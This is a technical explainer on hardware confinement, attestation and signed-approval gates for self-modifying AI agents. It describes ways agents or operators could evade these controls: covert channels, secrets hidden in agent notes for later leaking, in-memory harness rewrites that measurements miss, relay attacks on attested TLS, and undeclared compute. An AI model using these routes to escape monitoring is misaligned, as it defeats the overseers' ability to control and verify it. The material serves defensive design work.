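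The Airlock machine also keeps a log in which each record contains a hash of the one before it. It copies the records to an external ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger confirms its record, while the machine sends records of file accesses about every two seconds. If an attacker later took over the machine, records from the last few seconds could be lost, but older ones would survive.

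Abdollahi and colleagues claim four guarantees, provided that the hardware, the firmware and the Airlock machine work correctly. File and network rules stay in force after the agent's machine is compromised, and the agent can't read the stored credentials. The host can neither read nor alter what passes between the two machines. The agent can't prevent or change log entries.

Airlock's protections do not cover physical attacks, flaws in the chip or its firmware, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent, or the agent's misuse of services it has permission to use. Protecting the disk against rollback, in which somebody restores an older version of the files, takes additional software. Attestation can confirm which software the Airlock machine started with, but not whether anyone has compromised it since.

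The trusted computing base is larger than the idea suggests, because the Airlock machine runs a complete Linux kernel as well as the enforcer. Both have to handle requests that a hostile agent may have written to exploit a flaw. The agent can reach them only through two virtual devices, one for network-style connections and one for files. This leaves far less to attack than a normal operating system does, but a good deal of code still has to be correct.

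Airlock also can't monitor computations inside the agent's machine; it logs only files and connections. If an agent replaced parts of its own program in memory, as the Gödel Agent does, the log would show nothing until the agent accessed a file or the network. Airlock therefore limits the effects of such a change without preventing it.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much Airlock slowed an agent on 12 tasks, running each six times with and without it. The average task took 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, an increase of 7%. Work on the local machine slowed by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the overall increase was smaller because the agent spent most of its time waiting for a language model on a remote server. Recording everything in the external ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds.

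The 7% is a rough figure because the agent did not take the same steps each time. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, apparently because the agent needed fewer steps. Local time per step, which rose by 28%, is probably a better guide. Throughput for bulk data between the agent and the enforcer fell by 51–70%, so Airlock would slow an agent that moves large datasets more than one that writes code.

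Abdollahi and colleagues ran none of these tests on real Arm CCA hardware, because no commercial chip with CCA was available when they wrote the paper. They used an emulator to check that the system worked and a small development board to measure its speed. The board imitates the realm world in software and lacks the memory checks the isolation depends on. The researchers expect lower overhead on real chips, which seems plausible because newer hardware can deliver device signals without going through the host. They argue from the design that the system is secure, but their experiments tested only function and speed.

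Moving Airlock to chips already common in data centres would be difficult. Researchers can modify the open reference version of Arm's RMM, but a TDX version would need changes to Intel's signed module, and an SEV-SNP version would be harder still. Either would require the manufacturer's cooperation.

### Guillotine: hardware built for confinement

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes new hardware for the confinement problem. The adversary is a trained model that tries to study its sandbox in order to escape. Some processor cores run only the model, and others run only the hypervisor that supervises it. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, so the model can't reach that memory even if the software has a flaw. Keeping the cores and their caches separate also removes many side channels, which leak information through effects such as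 timing.

The hypervisor can see everything the model does. It can pause a model core, read and change its memory, clear any hidden state and switch it off. This is the reverse of a TEE, which hides the program from its host. Every request to a network card, disk or graphics processor must pass through the hypervisor, which can refuse it.

Guillotine also addresses self-modification directly. After the hypervisor loads the model's code, it can lock memory so that the model can't alter executable pages or create new ones. Apple already uses a similar technique to protect its operating system's kernel. Mickens and colleagues also mention locking the pages that hold the weights.

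The lock would stop a model from adding machine code, but an agent could still rewrite a typical harness. Many harnesses are written in Python, and the Python interpreter treats their code as data, so the agent could change it without touching an executable page. The agent could also change its prompts and notes, which are text. The threat model covers models after training, so a system like SEAL, which keeps changing its weights, would need an exception for approved updates.

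Guillotine has six levels of isolation and falls back on physical measures if the software fails. At the first level, a model works under the normal restrictions, and at the second it has fewer permissions and more monitoring. The third cuts off all the model's inputs and outputs but leaves the cores running for inspection. At the fourth, the machine loses power and its cables are disconnected. The fifth damages the cables so that somebody has to replace them by hand, and the sixth destroys the hardware, for instance by fire or flooding.

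Seven administrators control these levels. Loosening the restrictions takes five votes, and tightening them takes three. A model would therefore have to win over five administrators to get its restrictions loosened. It would also need five to block a tightening, because if it won over only four, the other three could still vote to tighten. The control console and the hypervisor exchange regular signals, and if the signals stop, the machine goes offline automatically.

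Mickens and colleagues built no prototype and measured nothing, so the design's overhead is unknown. Sending every request for a graphics processor through the hypervisor could add a lot of overhead for a large model. The design also relies on a detector that recognises when a model is misbehaving. Without one, its six levels of isolation are of limited use, because nobody would know when to move from one level to the next. They sketch several candidate detectors but otherwise assume that somebody else will supply a finished one.

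### The confinement problem and covert channels

The problem of confining a program is much older than TEEs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who gives private data to a program written by somebody else could stop it from passing the data to the program's owner.

Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds. Storage channels use files or other stored data that someone else can read later. Legitimate channels are messages the program is supposed to send, such as a bill whose amount also encodes a few bits of private data. Covert channels use side effects that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program could compute heavily for a moment to signal a 1 and pause to signal a 0, while another program on the same machine measured the changes in speed. Even if the signal is faint and noisy, a suitable code can still get the message through, but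 more slowly.

Access checks can close storage channels, but a program can still signal through routine services, for example by varying how much processor time it uses. Lampson wrote that a confined program could not leak if it called no other program, but he dismissed this rule as impractical. He also doubted that anyone could find every channel in a moderately complex system. In a 1975 reply, quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University (2007), Lipner wrote that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert channel seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

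Airlock has covert channels too. The agent's machine has to contact the host when it uses certain virtual device settings, and an agent working with a compromised host could encode data in the values or the timing. Competition for shared parts of the processor is another possible channel. Abdollahi and colleagues reduce these opportunities but don't claim to remove them.

A self-modifying agent also breaks Lampson's first condition, that a confined program must keep no information from one run to the next, because such an agent improves by keeping information. It could read a secret during a session without network access, store it in disguised form in its notes, and send it out in a later session with network access.

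Lampson's cheaper alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Whether that is good enough depends on how much data the agent has to move. The time needed is

t = S / R

where S is the size of the data in bits and R is the channel's rate in bits per second. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits.

| What leaks | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
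| A 256-bit key | 256 | About 4 minutes | Less than a millisecond |
| A 20-kilobyte harness | 160,000 | About 44 hours | 0.16 seconds |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 × 10¹² | About 254,000 years | About 93 days |

Limiting how fast data can leave the computer can protect the weights. Even at a megabit per second, the company would have about three months to notice a leak before all the weights were copied. This matters for self-modification because anyone could change a copy on another computer without passing through the company's gate.

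The same limit does almost nothing to protect a key. A channel too slow for stealing weights could take only a few minutes to leak the key that signs approved edits. The company has to keep such keys where the agent can never read them, as Airlock does with passwords. The limit protects the harness better than a key but less well than the weights, though the harness may contain little worth stealing.

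Permitted connections can be much faster than covert ones. The network card on Airlock's test board is rated at 2.5 gigabits per second, fast enough to send a terabyte in about 53 minutes. If the agent can read the weights and upload files to an approved site, it doesn't need a covert channel. The company would have to limit the total data the agent can send, including to approved sites.

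## Attestation: what a signed report proves

Suppose the company puts its approval gate in a confidential virtual machine and promises a regulator that no edit can bypass the gate. The regulator can't see the machine, its page tables or the people who run it. It gets only a signed report of a few kilobytes. If the hardware is sound, the report proves which software the machine loaded, but people can easily mistake it for proof of more than that.

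### One attestation from start to finish

Attestation begins when the machine starts. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which code built into the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel, and applications load last. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash in a protected register before handing over control. Malicious code can't remove its own hash, because the previous stage recorded it before the code ran, but it could still record false hashes for everything that loads later.

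If the gate runs in a confidential virtual machine, the regulator doesn't have to trust the host's boot sequence. The processor or its security firmware hashes the virtual machine's initial memory as the host loads it, so loading a different gate produces a different measurement.

A register has room for only one hash, so each new entry has to be combined with what is already there:

R_new = H(R_old || H(m))

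Here m is the file about to load, H is the hash function, R_old is the register's previous value, and || joins two strings end to end. Software can extend the register this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. The register returns to its starting value, usually zero, only when the machine restarts.

The regulator now sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The chip puts the nonce into a report with the measurements and the version numbers of its own firmware, and signs the whole:

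report = Sign_AK(measurements, firmware versions, nonce)

AK is the attestation key, a private key that only this chip should be able to use. *SinClave* (2023) explains that the nonce shows the report is fresh and the certified key shows it is authentic. If the company saved a report before replacing the gate and sent it later, the report would contain the wrong nonce.

To check the signature, the regulator needs to know that the key belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer fuses a secret into each chip during production, and a chain of certificates links the attestation key to the manufacturer's root key. Gloria Z writes that without that chain, people would know only that some key had signed the hash. The regulator also checks the firmware versions. Gloria Z argues that once a manufacturer has patched a flaw, a verifier should immediately treat machines on the older version as insecure.

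The last step is to compare the measurements with the expected values. If the company supplies those values, a match shows only that it loaded the file it said it would load. To learn what the file does, the regulator needs the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual. Many developers instead use a build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement of what it compiled. The regulator then has to trust the build service.

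Keeping the list of expected values up to date also takes a lot of work. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* argues that the infrastructure for maintaining these values largely does not exist for attestation based on Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). A verifier needs a value for every combination of firmware, bootloader, kernel and boot configuration in use. A company with five firmware versions, four bootloaders, ten kernels and five configurations could have 1,000 valid combinations, not counting changes to the harness. The same article cites an IDC survey in which 84% of IT leaders named validating attestations as their top obstacle to adoption.

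If everything matches, the regulator accepts the report. In commercial systems, a data owner often also releases a decryption key to the machine at this point.

### A harness in three versions

Self-modification makes the comparison harder because the approved software keeps changing. A loader inside the protected machine could extend the register with the hash of each new harness version before that version takes effect.

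Real registers hold 256 bits or more, but the rule is easier to follow with small numbers. Suppose the three versions have the hashes 12, 45 and 80. Instead of applying the outer hash function, we multiply the old register value by 7, add the new hash, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Event | Calculation | Register |
|---|---|---|
| The machine starts | | 0 |
| Version 1 loads | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
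| Version 2 loads | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 32 |
| Version 3 loads | 7 × 32 + 80 = 304 | 13 |
| The company goes back to version 1 | 7 × 13 + 12 = 103 | 6 |

Going back to version 1 gives 6 and not the original 12, so the company can't hide the fact that versions 2 and 3 ran. Leaving out version 2 would also show, because versions 1 and 3 alone give 67. But if the company restarts the machine and loads only version 1, the register returns to 12 and contains no trace of the later versions. (Anyone could work backwards through this toy rule. Nobody knows how to do that with a real hash function.)

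A regulator who receives the number 13 can't tell which versions produced it. The regulator could keep a list of every acceptable sequence, but that list grows quickly with the number of versions. If each version may load at most once and in any order, three versions allow 15 sequences and ten allow 9,864,100.

The machine therefore also sends a log of the individual hashes, 12, 45 and 80. The regulator repeats the calculation and gets 13, which matches the signed register, so nobody has removed, added or reordered an entry. The log can be stored on an ordinary disk, because any change to it would give a different result. The regulator then looks up each hash separately, so it needs only a list of ten approved versions instead of millions of sequences.

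If the agent wrote version 3 this morning, that version's hash won't be on the regulator's list. The log still shows that an unknown file loaded after version 2, and if the company later hands over a copy, the regulator can use the hash to confirm that it matches the file that loaded. But the regulator has to examine the copy to find out whether the edit was acceptable.

Chips differ in how well they support recording events after launch. Intel's TDX provides registers that software can extend while the virtual machine runs. AMD's SEV-SNP fixes its measurement at launch, so recording later events usually takes a virtual TPM, which imitates the security component in software. Sardar (2025) asks who owns the secret behind the virtual TPM's key in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and who signs that key. If the cloud provider does both, the regulator still has to trust the provider.

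### What is running now

A matching report directly proves only that the machine loaded the approved software. People may also take it to prove that this software is still running unaltered, that it will behave acceptably, and that nothing else is running, but none of these claims follows directly.

The nonce makes only the signature fresh, so a report signed today may contain a hash that the machine took three weeks ago. According to slides from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, complete freshness would require the TEE to repeat the measurement, but that is outside the scope of the work.

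Gloria Z points out that a kernel compromised after launch could alter programs, swap their libraries or edit their configuration without changing the launch measurement. A harness that rewrites itself in memory, as the Gödel Agent does, would leave the measurement unchanged even if the kernel were intact. The presence of a program also doesn't guarantee that it ever runs.

Hashing the machine's memory again every minute would not let the regulator check most of it, because a running program's memory changes constantly and the regulator would have no expected value to compare with each hash. The program that takes the hashes would also depend on the kernel it was supposed to check.

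Engineers can make attestation more informative by limiting what can change after launch. Gloria Z recommends an operating system image that contains little more than the kernel, a start-up program and the application, with no command shell or package manager. She also describes a design by Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, in which the launch measurement covers a configuration file and a small boot program. The boot program runs first, enforces the configuration, and adds the results of its checks to the signed report. The report therefore covers some conditions that arise after the launch measurement, but it would not reveal a kernel compromise that happens after those checks.

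This approach works well for a small, fixed approval gate but not for the agent's own machine, because the agent needs a shell, tools and writable files.

### What the measurement leaves out

Even at the moment of loading, a measurement covers only what its designers chose to hash. Suppose a setting can switch off the review step in the gate's code. If the machine hashes the code but not the settings file, the measurement is the same whether the review is on or off.

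Meta's Private Processing system runs AI features for WhatsApp inside TEEs, and the security firm Trail of Bits audited its design. According to Gloria Z, the auditors heavily emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. The measurement has to include any feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments that affect the promised properties. (An environment variable is a setting that the operating system passes to a program at start-up, and it can determine which files the program loads.) She considers gaps in the measurement perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since an attacker who finds one doesn't have to break a hash function or a chip.

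The gap is wider for an AI agent because its data work much like code. In tests by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent's stored notes made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A report that covered only the weights and the code would have been identical before and after that change.

The company could measure the notes too. Each time the agent wrote one, the loader would add its hash to the log, and the regulator could later demand the text and confirm that it was genuine. But the regulator would then have to read many notes and guess how they affected the model.

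Weights are easier to measure than notes, since a model in use normally has one fixed file. But Gloria Z warns that a hashing scheme that doesn't fully specify the order of the numbers could give two different models the same hash. For example, the numbers 1 to 6 can fill a table with two rows and three columns or one with three rows and two columns. A scheme that hashes only the numbers gives both tables the same hash, although the model would compute different things with them. Also, if the software hashes the weights and then rounds them to save memory, the hash doesn't describe the numbers the model uses.

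A system such as SEAL changes its own weights, so no regulator could have the hash of its next weights in advance. If a TEE ran the training routine, it could sign a record linking the old weights, the training data and the new weights. The regulator would still have to test the model to find out what it does.

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most of a large model's computation are separate devices with their own memory, so they need their own reports. Nvidia's H100 has an identity key and certificate chain, and a component on the chip measures its firmware. Gloria Z explains that the boot program in the confidential virtual machine should request the GPU's report and bundle it with the processor's. The processor and GPU can encrypt the traffic between them. A frontier model needs several GPUs, and the regulator has to check every one, because an unattested GPU could expose the model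 or run different firmware.

### Attesting behaviour

In 2004, Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed semantic remote attestation, which reports on a program's higher-level properties and not just its hash. The program runs on a trusted virtual machine, similar to Java's, that can inspect the program's structure and check its operations as they happen. The hardware attests to the virtual machine, which then attests to the program.

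This suits a self-modifying harness better than a fixed hash does. A property such as "opens no network connection" can remain true through a hundred edits, so the regulator wouldn't need a new expected value after each one. But the virtual machine can check only properties that somebody can define in terms of the program's operations, which rules out a property such as "does what its users want".

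Sadeghi and Stüble proposed property-based attestation in the same year. In one version, a trusted evaluator examines a piece of software and certifies that anything with its hash has a certain property. The verifier then checks for the property and doesn't need to know which software is running. This helps a company keep its code secret, and an updated version passes the check if the evaluator has certified it. Certification could become a bottleneck, however. The agent in Xu's experiment rewrote its harness over seven rounds in a single run, and the evaluator would have had to assess each result before it could take effect.

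*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks an agent's actions as they happen. It is for scientific computing clusters, where an agent runs with all the access rights of the researcher who started it. The threat is an honest agent that picks up an attacker's instructions from a data file or a compromised tool. Ordinary access controls don't stop this agent because its identity is valid and it has permission to read the files.

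Each job under AEGIS gets a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and sets limits on data volume and running time. On every node, a probe in the Linux kernel watches six kinds of system call, including those that open files, start programs and connect to the network. Once a second, the collector on the node signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads.

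Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack, three times each, on a real machine. AEGIS detected all of them about half a second after the attack began, by which time the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes (median figures). That is little data, but enough to hold a 256-bit key, which takes up 32 bytes. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time, but the probe slowed file opening by 24% and reading by 28% in tests that only opened or read files.

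The perfect detection rate is based on only four attacks, which Li and colleagues designed themselves. They present AEGIS as checking declared limits rather than recognising known attacks, but without its optional list of known attack patterns it caught three of the four in a controlled test. A profile that restricted only file paths caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

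AEGIS could help the company in the example. A profile could let the agent write only to a folder for proposed edits, and the verifier would detect a direct write to the harness within about a second. But Li and colleagues say the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. A harmful edit made through the approved folder would still comply with it, as would a harmful note in a permitted notes file.

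The larger difficulty is that AEGIS relies on the kernel, the collector on each node and the job scheduler being uncompromised. Its evidence has no hardware attestation, so an agent that took over the kernel could falsify that evidence. Moving the checks to a separate protected machine, as Airlock does for files and network traffic, would mean they no longer depend on the agent's kernel.

### Which machine sent the report

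The regulator will probably want a lasting connection to the gate, for instance to receive its logs. Encrypted internet connections normally use a protocol called TLS. They begin with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) built attestation into the handshake so that application developers would not have to implement it themselves.

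The report has to be tied to the connection. *Separate but Together*, by Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, says the user needs a guarantee that the connection ends inside the TEE. Otherwise a valid report could arrive over a connection that ends outside it.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that two such protocols lack a more basic check of whose server the client has reached. Intel's RA-TLS and TLS-a, a design proposed at the IETF, send the attestation report where TLS normally sends the server's certificate, so the client learns only what software the server runs. Somebody who controls the network could divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE.

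That would do limited harm if every TEE were sound, but an attacker who has broken one can use it to impersonate all the others. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft on the risks of remote attestation, describes the diversion attack as needing the attestation key of any one machine. Even a bank that guards its own servers perfectly could lose data if somebody extracts a key from a neglected machine elsewhere.

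Checking the server's certificate as well would prevent diversion but not a relay attack, in which the client receives a genuine report from one machine while its connection runs to another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, studied designs that send the report during the handshake. Using a version of the protocol that already prevented diversion, they tried seven ways of binding the report to the connection, such as including the server's public key or the client's random number. They analysed each with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none prevented a relay.

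These reports don't include anything derived from the secret that the two ends share for that connection. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-33697* describes how this affected Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI. The system's report was bound to a temporary key but not to the TLS channel, so anyone who obtained that key could relay the session. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could get the temporary key, which the software generates inside the TEE. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, the key can leak only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues say the designs fail even without physical access. One possible cause they give is poor random numbers, which might let an attacker guess the key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although Sardar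 and colleagues don't claim that this compromised any attested TLS product.

Several developers have accepted the findings. Sardar and colleagues first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and Cocos AI published its advisory the following March. In July 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable implementation, and the developers of the original IETF design withdrew it. Privasys moved two products to a different method in September. Sardar and colleagues consider Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system still vulnerable. Their draft is a work in progress, but ESORICS 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, accepted the underlying paper.

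An IETF working group called SEAT is developing a standard for attested TLS. The charter the IETF announced calls for a way to bind attestation evidence to the connection, fresh evidence for each connection, and formal analysis alongside the specification. The group has two competing designs.

One proposal keeps attestation in the handshake and binds the report to a transcript of the messages exchanged so far. Its proponents say this prevents the reuse of old reports. Sardar and colleagues reply that it still doesn't prevent relays, because the transcript contains no shared secret.

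The other design exchanges the evidence over the connection after the handshake is complete. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026) propose a version of it in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, so Sardar is not a neutral critic of the handshake design. Several of his co-authors also wrote the handshake design. In the minutes of IETF's *SEAT* group, Paul Wouters warns that an application might start using the connection before the attestation check has finished. IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* minutes from March 2026 show that only 7 of the 26 people who answered a poll had read the latest handshake draft, so a standard probably won't be finished soon.

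Researchers outside the IETF are also working on the problem. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties the report to the current connection, checks the server's identity separately, and works with existing applications. *TEE Anchor* adds proof of which organisation a machine belongs to, so a client can reject machines outside the data centre it trusts.

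Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines that call confidential computing broken, arguing that the researchers broke a particular protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells products in this field, but its point is sound. In a diversion or relay attack, the measurement can be accurate and the signature valid, but the client wrongly assumes that they describe the machine at the other end of the connection.

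### Computation that nobody declares

All these protocols protect an honest client and an honest server from somebody in between. But the company itself may also cheat the regulator. It could run the approved gate on one machine, connect the regulator to that machine, and let its agent modify itself freely on another. Every report would be true and every connection properly bound. Proof of ownership wouldn't help, because the company owns both machines.

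Gloria Z notes that the second machine could be another confidential virtual machine that the hypervisor starts on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitoring. The two are isolated from each other, so the approved one can't detect or report the other. The regulator could require the hypervisor to be measured as well, and accept only a hypervisor that won't start any other virtual machine. But that would put the hypervisor back into the trusted computing base.

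A small undeclared share of a large data centre is enough for serious work. The time needed is

t = N / (s × G × r)

where N is the number of operations, s is the undeclared share of the computing power, G is the number of GPUs, and r is the number of operations each GPU performs per second. Gloria Z considers 10,000 GPUs at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, with 1% of their capacity undeclared. The hidden share performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. It reaches 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. She rounds this to 100 days and calls the estimate very rough.

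The figure assumes that the GPUs always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the same job would take about 289 days. To make the job take at least a year even at full speed, an auditor would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the data centre's capacity. Adapting an existing model takes far less computation than training one from scratch, so a hidden successor could appear long before anyone reached the threshold.

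An auditor could look for undeclared work by measuring electricity use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one. The auditor could also repeat randomly chosen declared jobs to check whether they needed as much computing power as the company said. A third option is to have a GPU perform a quick calculation on a model's weights. A GPU that doesn't already hold the weights in its memory can't finish in time, so a late result suggests that it is doing undeclared work.

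None of these methods gives a firm limit yet, and Gloria Z lists the problem as one with no settled design. Counters built into the chip might give more detail, but researchers have used such counters to extract secrets from TEEs. She also assumes that the auditor knows about the data centre, but reports from declared machines cannot reveal one that was never declared.

### The manufacturer's keys

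Every step so far relies on the manufacturer's root key. Anyone who can use that key to certify a new attestation key can produce valid reports for any software, without owning a chip. Anyone who extracts the attestation key from a single chip can also forge reports, but only ones that appear to come from that chip. Researchers have demonstrated forged attestations on Intel's TDX.

A cloud customer may be content to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia, since those companies would risk their business by helping to steal a customer's data. That incentive gives less assurance to a government that wants to verify another country's AI development, because a state could order a manufacturer within its territory to certify false keys, and nobody checking a report could tell. Sardar (2026) argues that confidential computing undermines European sovereignty because it requires trust in chip makers outside Europe.

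Requiring signatures from several parties with different interests would help somewhat. If each party had checked the hardware itself, an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues certificates for websites, will independently verify systems hosted in Google's cloud. DigiCert calls itself a neutral third-party root of trust, but its service complements the provider's own attestation and doesn't replace the keys in the chips.

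Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Chip designs, supply chains and factories are closed to the people who rely on them, so a regulator can't confirm that a chip measures software correctly or that its secret key never leaves it. She argues for open designs that parties who distrust each other can all inspect, as they can with the Linux kernel and standard encryption methods. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square are already developing open security chips, and some of this work has reached commercial products, including Chromebooks.

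With an open design, engineers from several countries could check how a chip takes measurements and protects its keys. They still couldn't tell from the design whether the factory had followed it. They would also find it hard to inspect where the keys come from. A chip could derive its key from tiny physical variations left by manufacturing, so the factory wouldn't have to install one, but someone would still have to certify that the key belonged to a genuine chip.

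## Authorising a change: signing keys and hardware security modules

The company wants hardware that blocks unapproved changes but lets approved ones through, so that its agent can keep improving. Digital signatures make this possible. The machines that run the agent load only versions with a valid release signature. The key that produces this signature stays in a hardware security module (HSM), which uses it only after enough people have approved the version.

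### The approval gate, step by step

Suppose the agent is running as version 41 and proposes version 42. It writes the new files to a proposals folder. The gate copies them to storage the agent can't write to, and uses only the copy from then on. Otherwise the agent could submit a harmless file for testing and replace it afterwards.

The gate hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, along with the new version number and the hash of the previous version. The manifest has to cover the weights, harness, standing prompts and settings, because anything it omits can change without approval. A hash of the manifest identifies the whole release.

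A separate machine, with no network access and no real passwords, runs the new version on test tasks. It signs the scores together with the manifest's hash, so nobody can attach a good score to a different version. The gate could also require a mathematical proof or a statistical test at this stage.

The approvers then examine the change and the test results. Each approver who accepts the change signs the manifest's hash with a private key stored on a personal device, such as a smart card. Approvers should compute the hash on a computer the agent can't reach, because an agent that controlled an approver's screen could display one version and collect a signature for another.

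The HSM issues the release signature only if at least M of the N approvers have signed the same hash. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for such a check. The program hashes the update and goes through the signatures one by one, skipping any from a signer who isn't on the list of authorised signers and any repeats from the same signer. It tests each remaining signature against that signer's public key and accepts the update once it has counted enough valid ones.

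Their program runs on the device that receives the update. The company's machines could also run such a program, and would then not need a release key. But with an HSM, each machine needs to store only one public key, and the company can replace an approver without changing every machine.

The last component is the loader, a small program that starts the agent. It recomputes the hash of every file, compares the results with the manifest and checks the release signature. If anything is missing or different, it does not start that version.

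### How many approvals to require

With an M-of-N rule, an attacker has to obtain M keys to forge an approval. If N − M + 1 approvers lose their keys or refuse to sign, no change can go through.

| Rule | Keys needed to forge an approval | Missing signatures that block every change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring every keyholder's signature gives the best protection against forgery, but a single lost smart card would then stop all updates, including urgent repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest varying the number of required signatures with the type of change. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while adjusting a parameter within a fixed range might need fewer signatures.

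The HSM still holds the complete release key, so anyone who broke into it could sign without the approvers. Threshold signing avoids this by dividing the key into shares. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to use it. We draw the line y = 7 + 5x and give each person one point on it: (1, 12), (2, 17) or (3, 22). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point alone is useless, because a line can pass through it and cross the axis anywhere. If three people are needed, the line becomes a parabola, and so on. (Real schemes use very large numbers and calculate with remainders.)

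In threshold signing, the holders of key shares compute a signature together without ever reassembling the key. The company, an auditor and the regulator could each keep a share in their own HSM, so that someone who broke into one building could not sign a version. But under a two-of-three rule, the company and the auditor could release a version without the regulator.

### Keys for approved versions only

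Somebody could bypass the loader by loading the agent's files with a different one. To prevent this, the company can keep the weights encrypted on disk and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. When the machine starts, its trusted execution environment (TEE) creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. A key service checks that the report shows an approved loader and an approved version. If so, it encrypts the decryption key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it. A machine with an altered loader has a different measurement, so the service doesn't send it the decryption key.

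The company can treat passwords for tools the same way, for instance by giving the email password only to versions approved to send email. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for AI chips. Weights would leave a chip only in encrypted form, possibly readable only by other chosen chips, so a developer could ensure that a model ran only where its safeguards were in place.

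Sealed storage works without a key service. The processor derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and the measurement of the running software, so only the same software on the same chip can decrypt the data later. This is a problem for a system that keeps changing, because version 42 couldn't read data that version 41 had sealed. Version 41 could check that version 42 has a release signature and then pass the data on. Alternatively, the processor could derive the key from the identity of whoever signed the software. Every version with the same signer could then read the data, including old versions with known flaws.

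Old versions are a problem for the loader too, because a signature doesn't expire. If version 41 has a security flaw, an attacker could reinstall it, and the loader would find its signature valid. This is called a rollback attack. The usual defence is a counter in protected memory that can only go up. When version 42 takes effect, the counter moves to 42, and the loader refuses anything with a lower number. This works only if nobody can reset the counter. If version 42 has problems, the company can still go back to the old code by releasing it again as version 43, with new approvals.

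### A public log of approved versions

An outsider who sees one signed release can't tell whether the approvers have secretly signed another. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves someone signed an update, but proving that no one signed one would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds the key.

A public append-only log avoids much of this difficulty. The gate records the manifest's hash in the log, and the loader rejects any release that lacks proof of that record. A secretly signed version would then not load on the company's machines unless its hash was also public. Competitors could see how often the agent changed but not what had changed.

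The proof that an entry is in the log can be small. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The proof consists of the neighbouring hash at each level. For a million entries this is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The operator could still cheat by showing one log to the loader and another to the regulator, so the loader and the regulator need to compare their final hashes from time to time.

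### Two changes at the gate

In the table below, the agent first edits its harness and then, as in the SEAL experiments, trains its own weights on text it has written.

| Step | Harness edit (version 42) | Weight update (version 43) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits | 60 changed lines that make it retry failed commands | A 15-gigabyte file of new weights |
| The gate records | The hash of the new code | Hashes of the old weights, the training data, the training program and the new weights |
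| The test machine runs | Coding tasks the agent hasn't seen | Unseen questions, and requests the model should refuse |
| The approvers can read | Every changed line | The training data and scores, but not what the numbers mean |
| After the release signature | The loader starts version 42 and the counter moves to 42 | The key service gives the new weights' key to machines running version 43 |

The signatures look the same in both cases, but the approvers know much less about the weight update. They have to judge the new model from its test results, which cover only the situations somebody thought to test.

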